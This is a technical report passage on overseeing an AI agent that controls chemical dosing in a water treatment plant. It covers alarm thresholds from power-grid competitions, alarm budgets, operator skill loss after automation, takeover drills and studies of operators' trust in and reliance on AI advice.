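The two best entries each survived 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. In six of the other seven failures, the warning came only ten minutes ahead, often just after the opponent had disabled a major line. In the seventh, the runner-up gave its warning 75 minutes ahead and had no budget left to repeat it.

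The warnings were less accurate about location than about timing. Judging by the listed scores, only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area, while guessing would get three right on average. There were also many alarms for each useful one. The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test if that average held, and gave five valid warnings.

The winning entry searched up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if no sequence relieved the overload. The runner-up used rules to respond to overloads and a learned model to judge when an alarm was appropriate, which added a few points. According to van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, the third-placed team used a tree search that already looked ahead and so revealed critical situations early.

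Marot and colleagues then tried fixed alarm rules on two other controllers, one that did nothing and one that used simulation to search for good actions. A rule that looked for overloads after a line was lost gave successful warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for the do-nothing controller, but only 10 for the searching one. Simulating the loss of each vulnerable line in advance raised these counts to 21 and 13. A better controller solves the easy problems, and the failures that remain are harder to foresee. The same is likely in a water plant, where a rule tuned on manual operation may be poor at predicting when a capable agent will fail.

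No human operator took part in the scoring. The budget of 1.5 alarms a day is an assumption about attention, and nobody measured whether it is the right number. The timing also does not transfer to the example plant, where the operator needs 45 + 20 + 15 + 10 = 90 minutes after detection, so a warning 35 minutes ahead would be useless at night. The method does transfer, because the plant can still judge alarms by whether they arrive within a useful window and penalize each one.

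### What followed

In 2023 the organisers replaced alarms with alerts. Entries had to flag which line losses in the next hour they might be unable to handle. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper from the winning firm, Artelys, gives alert scores of 61, 49 and 47 for the top three. The scoring rule changed, so these scores can't be used to measure progress since 2021.

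Later work has not settled how to predict failures. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) sorted the failures of three grid controllers into five clusters with distinct causes and trained models to forecast the failures. The clusters could help designers write a separate alarm for each cause. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) lists measures of uncertainty and reliability among the things still missing. The grid tool it describes only assists the operator, who keeps full control.

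The research project AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* notice announced contests for 2026 on power grids, railways and air traffic. The grid contest no longer scored alerts, at least as *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Operating cost counted for 80% of the score and the use of renewable energy for 20%. The paper's controller, which uses optimisation and simulation instead of a learned policy, completed 189 of 208 test weeks, but the scoring did not require it to warn of failure in the other 19.

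Krame Kadurha and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether the grid would survive 3 to 17 hours after a candidate action. The classifiers ranked a surviving action above a failing one only 57% to 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were used to choose between actions rather than to decide when to call an operator, but the result gives little hope of dependable warnings many hours ahead. Where a monitor cannot predict a failure, the plant has to detect it quickly and have enough stored water to last until an operator responds.

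### Missed events and false alarms

Every monitor has a threshold, and lowering it catches more real events at the price of more false alarms. Let $p$ be the probability that a person is needed. An alert is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

where $C_F$ is the cost of an unnecessary alert compared with silence, and $C_M$ is the cost of silence compared with an alert when the event is real. The default values in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, published by the French grid operator for the 2023 environment, give an example. A false alert scores −1 and justified silence +1, so $C_F$ is 2. A failure scores +2 with an alert and −10 without, so $C_M$ is 12. Alerting pays once $p$ exceeds 2 ÷ 14, or one in seven.

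A water utility might rate a missed contamination event as 100 times worse than an unnecessary night call, which would put the threshold at about 1%. But $p$ has to be a real probability. A disagreement score or a Mahalanobis distance must first be calibrated against the outcomes of past events, and few plants have had enough serious events to do that.

When real events are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct alerts. Suppose a monitor checks the example plant every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year, and wrongly raises an alert in 0.1% of checks, which produces about 53 false alarms a year. If 12 real events occur and the monitor catches 11, about five in six of its alerts are false.

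False alarms also affect how operators handle real events, because operators respond less carefully to an alarm that is usually wrong. Suppose a sensitive monitor catches 95% of events but raises so many false alarms that the operator responds correctly only 70% of the time. Together they handle 67% of events. A more selective monitor that catches 85%, with an operator who responds correctly 90% of the time, handles 77%. These percentages are invented, but in such a case a designer who tuned the monitor without considering the operator's response would choose the worse option.

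Waiting for a second check ten minutes later prevents most false alarms caused by random blips, but it uses half of the night-time margin and doesn't prevent false alarms with lasting causes, such as a passing storm. It is often better for the control system to act at once without a person. It can switch to the fallback on weak evidence, leave a note for the morning, and call the operator only if the fallback also performs poorly or only a person can handle the event.

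A utility should be wary of a vendor who advertises how seldom its agent asks for help. In the robotics survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write that fewer interventions may save money with robots, but withholding needed help can undermine safety.

### How many alarms a person can handle

EEMUA 191, the industry guide that HSE recommends, and ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm management, give similar targets for a control-room operator. An average of about one alarm every ten minutes, or 150 a day, is very likely to be acceptable. About twice that is the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, and under ISA-18.2 floods should take up less than 1% of the time. As a guide, about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

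These targets are for someone at a screen, who can deal with many of the alarms in a moment. The grid competition's budget of 1.5 alarms a day is a hundred times stricter because each alarm requires serious study. Even that would be too many for the example plant at night, since 1.5 alarms a day arriving at random would wake the on-call operator on about half of all nights. A target of one or two unnecessary calls a month seems more realistic, though this is a judgement, not a figure from either document.

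Even when the average alarm rate is acceptable, the busiest ten minutes can bring more alarms than an operator can handle. When the chlorine feed fails, for example, the pump, the flow meter, both analysers, the interlock, the safety filter and the agent's monitor could each raise an alarm. The control system should group these alarms under the first cause and alert the operator once. Engineers should test this grouping with the agent running, because its response to the fault can set off further alarms.

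### What to put in the alert

Under ISA-18.2, an alarm signals a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. "Agent confidence low" does not meet that definition, since it gives the operator nothing to do, and a displayed confidence figure can also distort how far people rely on the agent. For the ammonia case, a useful message would be:

> Chlorine demand has risen from 1.0 to 1.4 mg/L in 20 minutes. River turbidity and temperature have not changed. The agent has raised the dose from 2.0 to 2.4 mg/L. The affected water will reach the outlet at 04:00. The reservoir can supply the town for 11 hours. Stop the supply pumps, then test for free chlorine and ammonia.

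The message includes the agent's own corrections because they hid the problem. It gives the deadline as a clock time so that a drowsy operator does not have to calculate it. It also gives the evidence and a first action, but does not name a cause. The grid entries were a poor guide to the location of the trouble, and a confident wrong guess could send the operator to the wrong pump and use up the whole 20-minute margin.

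The phone system should require an acknowledgement and call a second person if it doesn't receive one. Waiting five minutes before the second call uses up a quarter of the margin, and the second person may live further away.

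## Keeping operators able to take over

The night-time budget for a failed chlorine feed allows the operator 20 minutes to find the cause, with a 20-minute margin. This assumes that the operator still knows how to find it, which someone needs to check once the agent has chosen every dose for two years.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper on process plants and aircraft cockpits. The argument has five steps:

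1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators, including taking over when something abnormal happens.
2. Taking over requires skill at manual control, knowledge of how the process behaves, and an up-to-date picture of its present state.
3. People acquire and keep all of these by controlling the plant, so automation removes the practice.
4. Something is usually wrong when an operator has to take over, so the job then demands more skill than usual.
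5. Watching the automation is no substitute, because people cannot keep watching a screen on which almost nothing happens.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated plants may need to spend the most on training.

The first and fourth steps clearly hold for the example plant. Of the events on its list, the operator has to handle the false chlorine reading, the fuel spill and the nearly empty reservoirs, all of which are hard.

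The third step needs some adjustment because Bainbridge had in mind operators who steered the process by hand, and in water plants PID loops took over that work long before any agent. The agent takes over the daily decision about the dose, so operators no longer run the jar test, choose a margin, and see the next day whether they chose well. This puts their knowledge more at risk than their manual skill. Bainbridge thought that such knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them manually. *Bridging the Knowledge Gap* describes public utilities where experienced staff are retiring and process knowledge has traditionally passed informally from person to person. Operators hired after the agent arrives may never acquire this knowledge.

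Suppose such a recruit takes over when the chlorine residual is 0.7 mg/L, against a target of 1.0, and watches only the analyser at the tank outlet. The recruit raises the dose by 0.3 mg/L, which is the right amount, but the effect takes two hours to reach the outlet. Seeing no change, the recruit raises the dose by 0.3 mg/L again after 30, 60 and 90 minutes. The residual at the outlet reaches 1.0 mg/L after two hours and then climbs to 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.9 mg/L.

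### Lapses of vigilance

When people who have been supervising automation have to take over, they often respond more slowly or less well than people who were already in control. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It has several causes, which need different remedies.

Operators can lose vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal. Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not sustain this for more than about half an hour. People also monitor less well when they are not in control. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, describes an early experiment in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one.

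Competing tasks seem to explain part of this. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, review a flight-simulation experiment in which participants caught over 70% of engine faults when they did the monitoring themselves. They caught far fewer when automation did the monitoring and they had two other tasks to do by hand. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task. A water operator on the day shift has samples to take and pumps to repair, so the condition with competing tasks is closer to the job. The experiment therefore supports Bainbridge's fifth step, which is a reason to rely on alarms instead of on someone watching the screen.

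### Loss of situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The way a plant divides work between agent and operator may affect situation awareness during the day, but an on-call operator woken at 2 a.m. starts without it under any division.

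Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) with 204 university students, who acted as air traffic controllers in three half-hour simulations. For half of the students, the software found conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that were going to pass too close, and moved one aircraft to a new altitude. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided whether to act. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students had to catch without help.

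Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer (0.46 standard deviations) to resolve the missed conflicts, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many they resolved. Students with the less automated version raised more false alarms (a difference of 0.63 standard deviations).

Twelve extra seconds do not matter in a tank that holds two hours of water, but an effect of the same size in standard deviations might. If the time operators need to diagnose a fault has a standard deviation of 8 minutes, an effect of 0.46 standard deviations would add 0.46 × 8 = 3.7 minutes, nearly a fifth of the night-time margin. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over in this way.

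The result fits the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation went with better routine performance (average rank correlation +0.51) but worse performance once the automation failed (−0.34). Five of the nine experiments that tested a failure showed harm.

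The harm appeared greatest when automation chose the action as well as analysing information, with an average correlation of −0.90. Only two of the experiments behind that figure tested a takeover, and the same Berlin group ran both. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one of them. The figure is a reason for caution about agents that choose actions, but two experiments cannot establish a sharp boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses actions.

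### Loss of skill

A 90-minute experiment is too short to measure skill loss. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated wastewater plant. The procedure had at least 13 steps and a time limit of three or four minutes. A week later, the students were split into four equal groups. One practised the start-up again, one took a skill test, one rehearsed the procedure without touching the simulator, and one had no refresher. After another week, all the students had to start the plant without help. Refreshers reduced the number of mistakes, and practice reduced it most.

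This is good evidence for practising, but it doesn't show how fast an experienced operator forgets. The students had learned the task in two hours and kept it for two weeks. Someone who has chosen doses for 20 years probably forgets more slowly. A recruit who has never chosen a dose needs initial training, which a refresher cannot replace.

### Do professional operators show the same effects?

Most of this evidence comes from students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants who weren't students, and that those four show little sign of the predicted pattern. Only one of the four tested a takeover, using air traffic controllers, and it found no effect.

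Jamieson and Skraaning also studied professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed crews followed procedures in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator with different amounts of automation. More automation increased their situation awareness, and they handled failures no worse. Their talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes another simulator study, in which automation took a reactor from cold start-up to half power, again without the losses expected from more automation.

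Wickens and colleagues reply that the study of licensed crews was not a proper test because the computerised procedures never failed. Instead, a valve in the plant did not close, and a working aid might well help crews handle that. With eight crews in each condition, the study could also have missed a real effect, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for real workplaces.

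The two kinds of evidence are useful for different events at a water plant. The nuclear results are the better guide to a failed chlorine feed because, like the nuclear valve failure, it is a plant fault that occurs while the agent is working. The analyser that reads high makes the agent itself go wrong, so that case is closer to the missed aircraft conflicts.

Neither setting closely matches the job at the example plant. The nuclear crews worked in teams and were already at their screens, while the plant's night operator is alone at home. The students met a failure about every 15 minutes, while the example agent makes a dangerous error once in two years. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes its supervisor less likely to notice a problem and intervene effectively. The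 effect could therefore be larger at a real plant than among the students, although operators' experience would tend to reduce it.

### When an agent frees attention

An agent may also make people better supervisors by relieving them of tasks such as jar tests, which take up part of a morning, or the valve adjustments that operators at ENEOS used to make themselves. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* cites a proposal that automation can be a resource for workers when it takes over heavy or redundant tasks.

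Bainbridge reported early evidence that people control a single loop better by hand but do better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Pilots with an autopilot also reported planning in more depth when the aircraft had an emergency, but in less depth in abnormal outside conditions, which the autopilot was presumably handling. If water operators behave similarly, an agent that controls dosing would help them think about a broken pump but make them think less about changes in the river.

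Operators' free attention can also drift. In a simulator study that Gouraud and colleagues review, pilots with more automation and nothing to do tended to think about unrelated matters when they could have been planning the flight. A utility should therefore give operators tasks to do in the time that the agent saves. In the case of the analyser that read high, water was under-disinfected for twelve hours before the next hand test at 8 a.m. An extra test at 8 p.m., done in the time saved on dosing, would have found the fault at the start of that period.

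### Choices and their costs

Bainbridge's simplest proposal is to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She adds, "If this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided." The night shift at one plant she knew of practised without permission, switching to manual unless managers were present. Scheduled practice is safer because the utility can keep the limits and interlocks active and have a second person there.

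A short period does not work for chlorine, though, because with a two-hour contact tank, an operator who takes over for an hour never sees the result. Suppose each of the example plant's four operators chooses the doses for four hours every fortnight. The operators then control dosing for 8 of the 168 hours in a week, or 4.8% of the time. If the agent normally saves 13% of the chemicals, as at Drayton Valley, the saving falls only to about 12.4%. The sessions should take place in every season, including the spring melt, when manual dosing is hardest and mistakes have worse consequences. Switching to the PID fallback does not count as practice, because the operator still isn't choosing a dose.

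Simulator drills can include events that are too dangerous to stage with real water. *Using Simulators to Innovate Operator Training* describes a Californian wastewater plant that planned to train its operators on a custom simulator that included storm flows before they moved to a new process. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast reactions required high fidelity. For the example plant, a simple model with the right delays would teach the recruit not to add chlorine four times.

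The drills should cover the eight events on the event list, which the agent cannot handle alone. At one drill a quarter, each operator would practise each event every two years, a far longer gap than the one week in Frank and Kluge's experiment. Shorter refreshers can help in between. A research review reported by Ruhr University Bochum (2022) found that even watching a video can help people recall a skill, but that less experienced staff benefit more from practical exercises. The evidence from industry is encouraging but limited. In *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025), 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after virtual-reality emergency drills. Drills also take staff time, and a simulator that behaves unlike the plant can teach the wrong response. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, operators should use some drills to practise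 a general approach, such as stopping the supply before looking for the cause.

Another choice is to leave part of the task to the operator. Advisory mode doesn't really do this, because the agent still chooses the action, and Bainbridge warned that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves. It would be better for the operator to write down a dose before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to keep control of the coagulant while the agent sets the chlorine. The plant would lose some of the savings and accept more human error, and neither arrangement works at night when nobody is on site.

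On quiet shifts, operators need checks that make them think, with answers that are not on the screen. An operator could predict the outlet chlorine two hours ahead and later compare the prediction with the reading, or explain why the water needs less chlorine than yesterday. This takes a few minutes and exercises the knowledge that the agent makes redundant. Keeping a log is not enough because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It would be a mistake to keep operators alert by secretly making the agent fail, since Bainbridge expected artificial failures to destroy trust in the system.

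Better displays may also help, but Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) urge caution in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. They found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components, but not when it carried out procedures itself.

### How many plants one person can cover

An agent makes it tempting to give each operator more plants. The closest experiments concern parts of a plant. In *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, Zhang, Yin and Wang (2017) had seven trained students control one, three or four air-quality variables by hand in a simulated space cabin. The students' ratings of effort, anxiety and fatigue varied significantly with the load. Griffiths and colleagues found that takeover was less successful when workload rose. For each point a student's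 workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Neither result shows how many plants one operator can handle.

A utility can calculate how often two plants will need the same operator at once. Suppose each plant has 12 events a year that need an operator for three hours each. If the events are independent, the chance that a second plant already needs the operator is 12 × 3 ÷ 8,760, or about 0.4%. But storms and power cuts affect whole regions. If a quarter of events strike all the plants together, an operator with two plants must leave one waiting each time, so 0.25 × ½ = 12.5% of calls get no prompt response. With five plants, 0.25 × ⅘ = 20% of calls get none. Both figures already exceed the 10% failure probability that a risk analysis typically assigns to the operator.

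Limiting each person to one plant is expensive. Putting a second person on standby when the forecast is bad would cost less and remove much of the overlap, if the attendance rules allow it.

### Measuring takeover at a particular plant

Each plant can measure whether the agent weakens operators' skills or frees them to supervise better, provided it starts measuring before the agent takes control. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether operators respond slowly in a drill because of the agent or because the plant is difficult to run.

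The main measurement is the time from the alarm to the correct diagnosis. At night, the example plant's limit is 40 minutes after arrival, made up of the 20 minutes allowed and the full 20-minute margin. Observers should also record wrong actions and the time taken to stop the supply. Balaji, Shahab and colleagues (2023), in *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries*, show how much detail a drill can provide. Ten people handled 110 disturbances in a simulated chemical plant that shut itself down after two minutes if they failed. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

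Instead of using an eye tracker, a water utility can pause the drill and ask operators for the current flow, the last dose change and whether the reservoir level is rising or falling. It can also brief operators for 15 minutes before half of the drills. If the briefing brings their times back to the baseline, they lack awareness of the plant's state, and a better alert or shift handover may be enough. If they remain slow, they have probably lost skill and need practice.

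| Measurement | If the agent weakens takeover | If the agent frees attention |
|---|---|---|
| Time to diagnose a fault in a drill | Longer than the baseline | The same or shorter |
| Answers when the drill pauses | More errors | The same or fewer errors |
| Chlorine during manual sessions | More overshoot | No change |
| Faults that staff find before an alarm | Fewer | More |
| Overdue sensor calibrations | The same or more | Fewer |

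Maintenance may improve by day while operators get slower at taking over in night drills. If so, the utility should act on the drill results, because better maintenance doesn't help operators take over faster.

Small changes will be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, a plant would need about 75 drills before the agent is introduced and 75 after. The example plant runs 16 drills a year, so by comparing the year before with the year after, it can reliably detect only a change of about one standard deviation, or 8 minutes, which would use up two-fifths of the margin. The utility should therefore look at the slowest drills as well as the average. Any drill that takes more than 40 minutes is a failure that needs a remedy, whether or not the agent caused it.

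## Helping operators judge when to rely on the agent

A takeover drill starts with an alarm, so the operator knows something is wrong. On an ordinary day, the operator has to judge without an alarm whether the agent's latest dose makes sense. That judgement depends partly on trust, which Lee and See (2004) defined as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, call this the most commonly accepted definition.

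Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, such as entering a recommended dose or leaving the agent switched on. An operator who distrusts the agent may still leave it running because a broken pump needs their attention. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is in the current situation, so that the operator relies on the agent when it is right and steps in when it is wrong. An operator at the example plant should trust the agent in an ordinary storm but doubt it when the chlorine analyser is dirty.

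### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following the agent when it is wrong. When the analyser read too high, the agent cut the chlorine dose from 1.8 to 1.5 mg/L over a day. An operator who assumed that the agent had found a saving would be over-relying on it. In closed-loop mode, an operator can over-rely on the agent by doing nothing, so the log doesn't record it.

Under-reliance means rejecting the agent's decisions when they are right. Suppose a storm washes organic matter into the river, and the water's chlorine demand rises from 1.0 to 1.4 mg/L. The agent raises the dose from 2.0 to 2.4 mg/L. The outlet analyser keeps reading 1.0 mg/L for two hours, because the water leaving the tank entered it before the storm. An operator who sees the dose rise while the residual is on target may put the dose back to 2.0 mg/L. Two hours later, the residual drops to 0.6 mg/L and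 the interlock stops the supply.

A plant needs to measure both errors:

$$O = \frac{\text{wrong recommendations followed}}{\text{wrong recommendations}}, \qquad U = \frac{\text{correct recommendations rejected}}{\text{correct recommendations}}$$

An operator who always follows the agent has $O = 1$ and $U = 0$, and one who always rejects its advice has $O = 0$ and $U = 1$. Srinivasan and Thomason use these measures but count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

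In one study, participants made 30 decisions each. For each decision, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI assistant's recommendation and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant. Doctors making diagnoses accepted 26% of wrong recommendations when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct recommendations when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The study did not assign trust levels at random, so people who trusted the assistant more may also have differed in other ways.

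### The formaldehyde-plant experiment

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) describe a test that is closer to running a plant than diagnoses or exam questions are. They built a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, and gave some participants a reinforcement learning agent in advisory mode. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and on average they rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5.

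Abbas and colleagues report 47 participants, but their two groups, 23 people working without the agent and 25 with it, add up to 48. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, a companion analysis by Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), also gives 48. Both groups had alarms, trends and written procedures on screen. The group with the agent also had a panel showing a likely cause, a shortened procedure and, where the procedure called for one, a value to enter.

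Two models produced the advice. The first was a dynamic influence diagram, a map of how faults, readings, actions and costs affect one another over time, which the team built mainly from the physics of the process. For each possible action $a$ it calculates the expected utility

$$EU(a) = \sum_j U(a,h_j)\,P(h_j \mid \varepsilon)$$

where $h_j$ are the possible states of the plant, $\varepsilon$ the current readings, and $U(a,h_j)$ the value of taking action $a$ in state $h_j$. The diagram works with ranges, so it can recommend only an interval. The reinforcement learning agent then suggests an exact value, which the panel displays only if it falls inside the interval. In one scenario the diagram recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 m³/h and the agent suggested 5.6, so the participant saw 5.6. If the agent had suggested 9, the participant would have seen only the interval.

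This check takes little compute, engineers can inspect it, and it would suit a dosing agent. However, it still accepts a poor value inside the interval, and both models use data from the same sensors.

Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

1. The automatic control of nitrogen flow to the methanol tank fails, and the participant has to set the flow by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The participant switches to a slow backup and reduces the pump power in the meantime to keep the tank pressure up.
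3. A temperature control fails. The usual correction does not work, so the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator makes the repair.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues give the average times:

| Scenario | First action, without and with the agent | Correcting action, without and with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nitrogen control | 276 s and 107 s | 339 s and 259 s |
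| 2. Nitrogen supply | 267 s and 63 s | 361 s and 155 s |
| 3. Temperature control | 190 s and 117 s | 788 s and 680 s |

The supported group was faster throughout, but the difference was statistically significant only for the first action in scenarios 1 and 2 and the correcting action in scenario 2. The final outcomes, such as a safe recovery, a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

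The accounts of overall performance conflict. The preprint, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), reports a lower score for the supported group in its results section but better performance for the same group in its discussion section. The journal version reports a higher score for the supported group. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found better performance with the agent in the first two scenarios and no difference in the third. The score depends on how quickly participants cleared the alarm, so the times in the table support the journal version.

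Abbas and colleagues also report less workload with the agent. The companion analysis found no significant difference in total workload, only less frustration.

The result on situation awareness matters most for an operator's judgement. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract that awareness increased, but their results show lower scores with the agent. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found significantly lower scores on questions participants answered during the scenarios, and no significant difference in how participants rated their own awareness afterwards. The answers given during the scenarios are better evidence, because people cannot easily report what they failed to notice. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect over-reliance and recommend using the agent's advice mainly when time is too short for the normal procedures. By that standard, a water operator with an hour to spare should usually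 work through the procedure.

The advice was also hard to use when participants were busiest. As alarms piled up in the third scenario, supported participants matched the prescribed actions less accurately and reported more workload. A plant that expects alarm floods should let the fallback act instead of giving the operator more numbers to enter.

An operator's reported trust in an agent may not match how much they relied on it. One participant had access to the agent but followed the written procedures instead, failed to recover the plant, and then gave the agent a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues think the participant concluded that following the agent would have worked better. A utility that surveyed only trust would not have learned that this participant hadn't relied on the agent.

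The experiment cannot show whether the participants would have caught a bad recommendation, because Abbas and colleagues treated the agent's values as optimal. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a later study with the same simulator, instead uses the behaviour of four groups of 23 people, one of which had AI support, to predict who will respond correctly to alarms.

### Comparing ways to improve calibration

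Experiments outside industry have tested how people respond to wrong advice. In one, reported in *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 apparently lay participants each answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes. The AI was right 77.5% of the time. The participants were right 64.6% of the time alone and only 67.5% after seeing the AI's answer. They relied on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others, abandoning 94 of their 203 correct answers (46%) when it was wrong and keeping 281 of their 481 wrong answers (58%) when it was right.

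Chen and colleagues then tested six kinds of support, each with 18 people. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested different introductions to an AI that scores skin lesions for cancer. Their 418 lay participants in the UK each judged 15 cases. Srinivasan and Thomason tested explanations and pauses that appeared only when a participant's trust was very low or very high.

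| Method | Result | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed confidence | More correct decisions (p = 0.004) | Apparently lay (Chen and colleagues) |
| Reasons for the advice, shown when trust is low | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Lay people and doctors (Srinivasan and Thomason) |
| Reasons to doubt the advice, shown when trust is high | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | Lay people and doctors (Srinivasan and Thomason) |
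| Stated limits | Small and inconsistent effect | Lay (Ventura and colleagues) |
| Ten-second pause when trust is high | Less over-reliance | Lay (Srinivasan and Thomason) |
| Questions that prompt reflection | No significant change (p = 0.302) | Apparently lay (Chen and colleagues) |
| Record of the AI's and the user's past performance | Weak evidence of improvement (p = 0.092) | Apparently lay (Chen and colleagues) |

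Showing operators the agent's confidence looks promising, but only if the figure is accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason deliberately made one of their assistants overconfident, so that when it displayed 90% confidence, it was right about 77% of the time on average. A dosing agent that received a false chlorine reading would be overconfident in the same way.

Explanations helped most when participants saw them only with selected recommendations. When Srinivasan and Thomason showed doctors supporting reasons with every recommendation, the doctors' final decisions got worse. Chen and colleagues attribute better decisions to text explanations in their abstract but to visual explanations in their detailed results, so their findings are hard to use on this point.

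Telling people about an AI's limits did little to match their trust to its performance. Ventura and colleagues introduced the AI to one group with a warning that rotating or blurring an image slightly could change its score a great deal. They then measured calibration by comparing each person's trust with the AI's performance. When trust was measured case by case, the set of cases a person happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, while the introduction added about 3%. Part of that gap arises because most of the comparisons used the AI's performance on those same cases. In the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%. A utility should still tell operators about the agent's limits, but should not expect one training session to calibrate their trust.

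Calibration also did not improve with experience over the 15 cases, perhaps because the participants never learned the correct diagnoses. An operator who watches the agent for a year without hand tests is in a similar position. The record of past errors should therefore show what the agent recommended, what result it predicted, and what a sample or an inspection later found. An advisory period, such as the one at ENEOS, is a good time to start this record.

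Having operators write down a dose before they see the agent's is sensible but not enough by itself. Chen and colleagues' participants all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and they still gave up nearly half of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Having operators pause briefly after they see the advice may help more, because that is when people change their minds.

These findings are hard to apply to a plant mainly because the agent rarely fails. The AI was wrong in 22% to 36% of cases in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Srinivasan and Thomason. The example agent acts every ten minutes and makes a dangerous error once in two years, or about once in 105,000 actions. Its operators will nearly always trust it highly, with good reason. A warning triggered by high trust would therefore be on the screen almost all the time, and reasons to doubt the advice worked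 less well when participants saw them with every recommendation. Srinivasan and Thomason also could not reliably infer trust from how people used the system. The plant should therefore base its prompts on the situation, such as readings that disagree, and not on the operator's state of mind.

### What to show about a control policy

A control policy, unlike a one-time diagnosis, keeps acting on a plant that responds after a delay. The operator needs to see the agent's planned actions, their predicted effects, the limits constraining them and which inputs may be unreliable.

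Suppose the example plant has the lower dose limit of 1.7 mg/L when its analyser reads high. At 8 p.m. the true residual is 0.9 mg/L and the analyser reads 1.3. The display could contain four lines:

| Item | Display at 8 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Intended action | Lower the chlorine dose from 1.7 to 1.6 mg/L |
| Expected effect | Outlet reading falls from 1.3 to 1.2 mg/L by 10 p.m. |
| Binding limit | The lower dose limit of 1.7 mg/L is blocking this change |
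| Suspect input | Chlorine demand appears to have halved, from 0.8 to 0.4 mg/L, while temperature and organic matter are unchanged. Last hand test: 12 hours ago |

Operators need to see the dose the agent chose next to the dose the plant is applying, because a limit or a safety filter may have changed the agent's choice. Otherwise, an operator might credit the agent with a good dose when the agent had chosen a lower one.

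The expected effect should include a time and a number so that somebody can check it. At the formaldehyde plant, the panel showed the recommended action and the possible consequences of the fault. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest adding a "What If" display that shows what would happen if the operator took the advice. For chlorine, the display should also show the expected effect of not changing the dose, because the operator in the storm example needed to know that the residual would fall to 0.6.

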